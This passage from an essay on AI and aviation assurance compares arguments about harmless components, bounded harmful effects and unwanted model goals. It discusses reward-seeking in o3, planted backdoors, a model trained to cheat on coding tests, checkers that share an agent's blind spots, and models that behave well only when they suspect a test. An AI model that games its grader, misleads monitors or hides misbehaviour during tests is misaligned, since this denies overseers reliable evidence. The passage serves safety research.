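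Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose targets they knew. They trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the targets of the grader and leadership models in all four sets of tasks, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of the four. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but would also excuse a failure of the method. Better support for the method comes from a model trained separately by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, which had learned to cheat on coding tests. In one set of tasks, this model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

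The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early version of o3 below its original level, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues do not claim to know whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their measure would give the same result either way.

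They did not try to remove the tendency, but they explain why it could be difficult. In CoinRun, moving the coin in some training levels works because running right then earns less reward. Adding new situations may not work for a model that follows its grader, since each new situation comes with a grader too. If the model correctly anticipates what will earn reward, it scores as well as a model with the intended goal, so training does not correct it.

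| Fault | Can someone list triggers and outputs? | What does naming a goal add? | Can developers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Yes, if they know the trigger | Little | Easily with the original weights, but it survived safety training |
| CoinRun agent | The trigger, but not the moves | Predicts that it will run through the wall | Different training levels prevent it |
| Planted reward-model objective | Mostly, as 52 biases | Predicts the five biases that training did not reward | Training stopped the confessions but not the behaviour |
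| Emergent misalignment | No | Unclear, and a persona may fit better | It can disappear from standard tests and return with a cue |
| Reward-seeking in o3 | No, because the outputs change with the model's beliefs | Predicts how they change | Untested, and probably difficult |

The two faults that are easiest to list are the two that researchers planted in full. They were easy to list partly because someone had written the list before training began, which nobody had done for o3.

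## What each description asks a verifier to show

A verifier rarely receives a list of what might be wrong with a trained model, as the researchers who planted faults had. The verifier still has to support some claim about the model before anyone relies on it. Which claim that is depends on whether people describe the worry as an extra function, a harmful effect or an unwanted goal:

- **Claim A**: no part of the system beyond what its requirements call for has an unacceptable impact.
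- **Claim B**: the system's harmful effects stay within stated limits, whatever causes them.
- **Claim C**: the model has no disposition to pursue an outcome that its developers did not want.

Claim B nearly implies claim A, because a system with no unacceptable effects has no part that produces one. Claim C is independent of both. A hatch lock that opens only above landing pads would prevent the van-seeking drone from leaving a parcel beside a van, but the drone would still fly to vans. Conversely, the 737 MAX's MCAS caused two crashes, though nobody would say it had an unwanted goal.

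### Claim A: no harmful extra part

Claim A is the Overarching Property called Innocuity. Engineers cannot support it for a neural network in the usual way, because they cannot tell which weights, if any, are not needed to meet the requirements. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, looked for another way in an FAA-sponsored study of a battery monitor. The battery powers an aircraft's data recorder for several minutes when the normal supply fails. One network estimates how much the battery has aged and another estimates its remaining charge. These estimates could reduce how often the battery needs maintenance.

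Their argument for Innocuity starts from harm and has three steps:

1. A safety assessment identifies every way in which the network could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. The network's requirements deal with each of these.
3. The network meets its requirements.

If all three hold, no part of the network, required or not, can have an unacceptable impact, so nobody has to identify the unrequired parts. Paul and colleagues call this an "ad-hoc solution" because they have no principled way to identify those parts.

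The third step is the property called Correctness, so this argument cannot establish Innocuity for a network that lacks it. Daw and Holloway nevertheless report that engineers established Innocuity for the battery monitor, even though their data did not represent real conditions well enough to fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness. In the 2023 design, all the data came from four batteries in a laboratory, and the network that estimates charge was trained on only one of them. Daw and Holloway don't explain how the engineers established Innocuity without fully demonstrating Correctness. It may have been enough that the consequences of the monitor failing were minor. A verifier who has established claim A for this monitor knows that it is harmless, but not that its estimates are right.

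Paul and colleagues' 2026 runway-alignment study describes a higher-stakes system, a hypothetical one that keeps an aircraft's nose on the runway centreline after touchdown. Its failure could be catastrophic, and there may be no human able to override it. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit with a filter for unusual inputs and a small network. The network takes an image of only 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. A flight management system compares the three units' estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

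The researchers used an existing network that had trained on about 179,000 images from a flight simulator. Its average squared error was roughly four to six times as large on night images as on daytime ones. All the images showed a single runway from a camera on the right wing, so the units on the nose and left wing would presumably need their own data.

The argument for Innocuity again goes through the failure conditions one by one, but it no longer relies only on the network's own requirements. A network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has not seen before, and nothing inside the unit can reveal the mistake. Paul and colleagues therefore allow a component further along to handle it. In their example, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This rule is only an illustration, and it has an obvious gap,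 since it does not apply when two or three units give the same wrong position. Networks trained on similar data might well make similar mistakes.

The study also counts any behaviour of the network that can lead to a higher-level failure as a failure condition, even if an AI engineer would consider that behaviour normal. One failure condition on its list is hazardously misleading steering data. This would cover a network that had learned to follow a painted line that usually, but not always, runs along the centre of the runway, even if nobody had discovered that the network was following the line. The study therefore starts with the wording of claim A, about parts, but supports something much closer to claim B, about effects.

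The argument does not cover failure conditions that nobody listed, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove a list complete for systems in real-world environments. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies the Overarching Properties to another network, in a system that recognises which lamp is plugged into an aircraft's electronics by measuring how its voltage changes with current. Mistaking another device for a lamp could start a fire. The properties helped the engineers uncover several related "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt the argument for approval. According to Daw and Holloway, these included difficulties in specifying the defined domain and in deciding how much verification was enough, which other approaches had left implicit.

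One unlisted failure with an unacceptable impact would refute the argument, and engineers can search for such failures mathematically as well as by testing. Cofer (2023) reports that formal verification of a small collision-avoidance network revealed an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. Formal verification can cover a whole range of inputs instead of a sample, but someone must first write down the property to check. This can be done for a property such as "turn away when an intruder is this close", but nobody knows how to write "has no unwanted goal" in that form.

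### Claim B: limits on harmful effects

Run-time assurance is the most direct way to support claim B. Engineers accept that a learned component may misbehave, so they monitor the system while it operates and switch to a safe action before the misbehaviour does harm. Cofer demonstrated this on an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway, using a camera and a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline.

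Three monitors estimate the same distance without the network. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. If GPS fails or becomes less accurate than the camera, a conventional vision program finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. If neither is available, an inertial monitor starts from the last good estimate and adds up measured accelerations. A selector uses the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps the aircraft resume normal speed after an intervention.

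A simplified version of the halting rule shows how this bounds the harm. Let *e* be the estimated distance from the centreline, *u* the monitor's uncertainty, *v* the speed, *b* the braking deceleration and θ the angle at which the aircraft is drifting away from the centreline. Let *w* be the distance at which its wheels would leave the runway. Ignoring delays, the aircraft can still stop safely if

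*e* + *u* + (*v*² / 2*b*) sin θ < *w*.

Suppose the aircraft is 4 metres off the centreline and moving at 10 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and a drift of 10 degrees. It needs 25 metres to stop and drifts about 4.3 metres sideways in that distance. Adding the 4-metre offset and 1 metre of uncertainty gives a total of 9.3 metres, which is safe if *w* is 10. If GPS fails and the uncertainty rises to 2 metres, the total is 10.3 metres, and the monitor can no longer guarantee a safe stop. At half the speed, with the same 2 metres of uncertainty, the sideways drift would be only 1.1 metres and the total 7.1. Slowing down early leaves time for the network's estimate to improve or the monitor's uncertainty to fall, without an unnecessary halt on the runway.

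The inequality doesn't refer to the network, so it makes no difference whether the aircraft is drifting because of glare, a wrong weight or a learned preference for the painted edge line. Cofer used this in testing by deliberately training networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's team also generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct, which no one could do for the network.

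NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) also state their aim in terms of effects in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. They want a learned component to contribute correctly and consistently to the system's functions and not to contribute to failure conditions at the level of the aircraft. The evidence they recommend covers all of development, from the requirements and training data to the trained model, the program that runs it and its place in the larger system. But they consider only networks that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze, so their advice does not cover the reinforcement learning that produced the imaginary drone. They also leave open how much evidence is enough for each level of criticality.

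Claim B does not cover whether the system does its job. An aircraft that halts whenever its network is wrong stays on the runway but may never reach the gate. The claim also covers only the harms that somebody thought to limit. A limit on misplaced parcels would not prevent the drone with the hatch lock from hovering beside a van until its battery runs out and then falling on someone. If Cofer's aircraft left the runway even once while its monitors were working as designed, the claim would be false for that aircraft.

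The record of aircraft accidents suggests that setting the right limits is harder than enforcing them. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that failed to deal with a hazard, citing the 737 MAX as an egregious example. If they are right, claim B is weakest where engineers decide which hazards to list, which is also the weak point of the argument for claim A.

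Aviation's monitors have another advantage that may not carry over to goals. A badly trained steering network makes mistakes, but it does not search for ways past the monitors. Luettig and colleagues observe that aviation's certification process "assumes human-designed systems with good intentions". An agent that pursues an outcome by varied routes might try to get around a limit, as the drone does with a fallen branch. Engineers can still bound its effects, but they have to plan for the worst it could do, not just the most likely mistakes.

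### Whether to assure the system or the model

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that only claim B is worth pursuing. They call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and want engineers to work on using AI safely instead of trying to make it safe. Engineers would treat the model as an untrusted black box, identify the harms that the whole system could do in its actual setting, and surround the model with independent checks so that no single failure causes an accident.

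They see a continuum of systems. Self-driving cars are at one end, with AI mainly handling perception inside a conventionally engineered system. Next, developers build systems with AI for one purpose, such as logistics. Because the purpose is known, engineers can identify the hazards and work out how dependable the system has to be. Products that add little to a language model are further along, and general-purpose agents that write software, conduct research or book travel are at the far end.

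Bloomfield and Rushby argue that alignment is intractable because a language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects, and training can never suppress them all. This argument applies better to scattered errors than to a hidden objective. If one disposition causes many bad actions, a developer who found and removed it would prevent all of them at once, although the experiments on planted objectives show how hard both steps can be. Bloomfield and Rushby may be right that alignment is intractable, but the number of defects doesn't show this for unintended goals.

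The main reply is that engineers can enforce a limit only if they can specify the harm and detect it in time. This is easy for a taxiing aircraft, because "off the runway" is a region on a map, but it is often very hard for a general-purpose agent. Such an agent might occasionally add a subtle flaw to a company's software, or summarise research in a way that favours one conclusion. The harmful output looks like ordinary work, and spotting it may take as much skill as doing the work properly. The agent's developer also may not know where customers will use it.

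Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness for such agents is not easy to specify or check, and that people tend to know it only when they see it. In their 2024 paper, they also accept that their traditional approach is difficult to apply to general-purpose models because the setting and surrounding safeguards are typically unknown. The companies that build applications would have to do the hazard analysis.

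Their answer is to use more kinds of check. Conventional software can verify some AI-generated solutions, such as a timetable that must satisfy fixed rules. Engineers can probe for bias by running several copies of a model on slightly different inputs. Where only AI can do the checking, they want checkers that differ from the model and are demonstrably more reliable than it. They also want society to become more resilient, so it can recover from harms the checks don't prevent. They give little priority to more extreme dangers, because in October 2025 they considered human-level general AI remote. Progress since then makes that forecast look doubtful, but the case for outside checks doesn't depend on it.

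How much an AI checker helps depends on whether it misses the same things as the agent it checks. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's actions is harmful and the checker misses one harmful action in a hundred. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of harm this agent does, one action in 100,000 is harmful and gets through. But if the two models learned from similar text, the checker might share the agent's blind spots and miss half of the harmful actions, so that one action in 2,000 is harmful and gets through. A verifier also has to consider whether the checker might have an unwanted goal, such as letting certain actions pass. For general-purpose agents, a verifier who starts with claim B may therefore also need claim C, at least for the checker.

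### Claim C: no unwanted disposition

Developers of advanced models already make alignment safety cases, in which they argue that a model will not cause serious harm by pursuing something nobody wanted. They can argue that the model is incapable of the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or, as in claim C, that the model has no disposition to attempt it.

The available evidence for claim C includes ordinary tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, records of training, audits like those done on models with planted objectives, and experiments that change what a model believes about its grader. Each can uncover an unwanted goal, but no one knows how often each misses one that arose unplanned. Aviation engineers can at least say which requirement each test addresses, but there is no comparable list of the situations in which an unwanted goal would show up.

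Bloomfield and Rushby, writing from safety engineering, examined company and national frameworks in 2024 and found only weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The usual remedy was to adjust the model, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They were less critical of a proposal called guaranteed safe AI, which combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier, but they found only three of the eight steps of traditional safety engineering in it, and hazard analysis was one of those missing.

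The grounds for an alignment safety case matter. A developer might argue that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing something nobody wanted. An outside reviewer might agree, but mainly because the models are not yet capable of such harm, not because the safeguards or alignment training are good enough.

METR agreed with the conclusion mostly because of what the models could not do, which is not evidence about what they were disposed to pursue. A reader who knew only that METR agreed could easily mistake this for support for claim C. The models' inability is not quite evidence for claim B either, since a limit on capability is not a safeguard and may disappear in the next model. A developer who relies on that limit has to make the argument again for each new model, and at some point will need one of the other grounds.

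What would refute claim C is also less clear. One trip off the runway refutes a claim that the aircraft stays on it, but one harmful act by a model may be a mistake, a response to a misleading prompt or the result of a bad persona. To refute claim C, an investigator has to show that the model brings about the same unwanted outcome across varied situations. The tests of o3 showed this for whatever the model believed its grader rewarded. People may also disagree about whether a goal is still present when a later stage of training cancels its effects. A verifier would have to settle that question before saying that a model has no such disposition.

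### When a model recognises a test

Much of the evidence for claim C comes from how a model behaves in tests, and this evidence is weaker if the model can tell it is being tested.

Imagine a model with an unwanted goal that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Let *s* be the share of tests in which it is suspicious, and *m* the chance that it misbehaves in a test when it isn't. The chance that it passes a test is then

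1 − (1 − *s*)*m*.

Suppose a model with the unintended goal always passes a test when it is suspicious and passes half the time otherwise (*m* = 0.5). If it is never suspicious, it passes ten independent tests in a row about 0.1% of the time. If it is suspicious 96% of the time, it passes each test with probability 0.98 and all ten about 82% of the time. A model without the goal might pass all ten every time, so ten passes would hardly distinguish it from a model that has the goal but is usually suspicious.

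A real model that often suspects it is being tested may not be like this one. It may consider the possibility without concluding that it is in a test, or reach that conclusion and act no differently. If it suspected a test just as often with ordinary customers, and in the same kinds of situation, its good behaviour might carry over to real use. But frequent suspicion means that something other than good goals could explain good behaviour in tests, and more tests of the same kind won't rule out that explanation.

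Evidence for claim B can avoid this problem because testers do not need the model's cooperation. To find out whether the hatch lock ever opens away from a pad, they can send the release signal themselves in every kind of street. Cofer tested the taxiing aircraft's monitors with deliberately bad networks. A company could test a cap on an agent's spending by having a person with the agent's access try to exceed it. The real agent's suspicions during the test do not affect whether the bank refuses the payment.

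This advantage shrinks as the limits depend more on the model. If the safeguard is another AI system that reads the agent's explanations, testers need to know what the agent would write to mislead that system. They can ask the agent to try, but it might recognise the test and hold back its best attempt. They can also write misleading explanations themselves, but these may be easier to catch than the agent's. Evidence for such limits is therefore open to some of the same doubt as evidence about the agent's goals.
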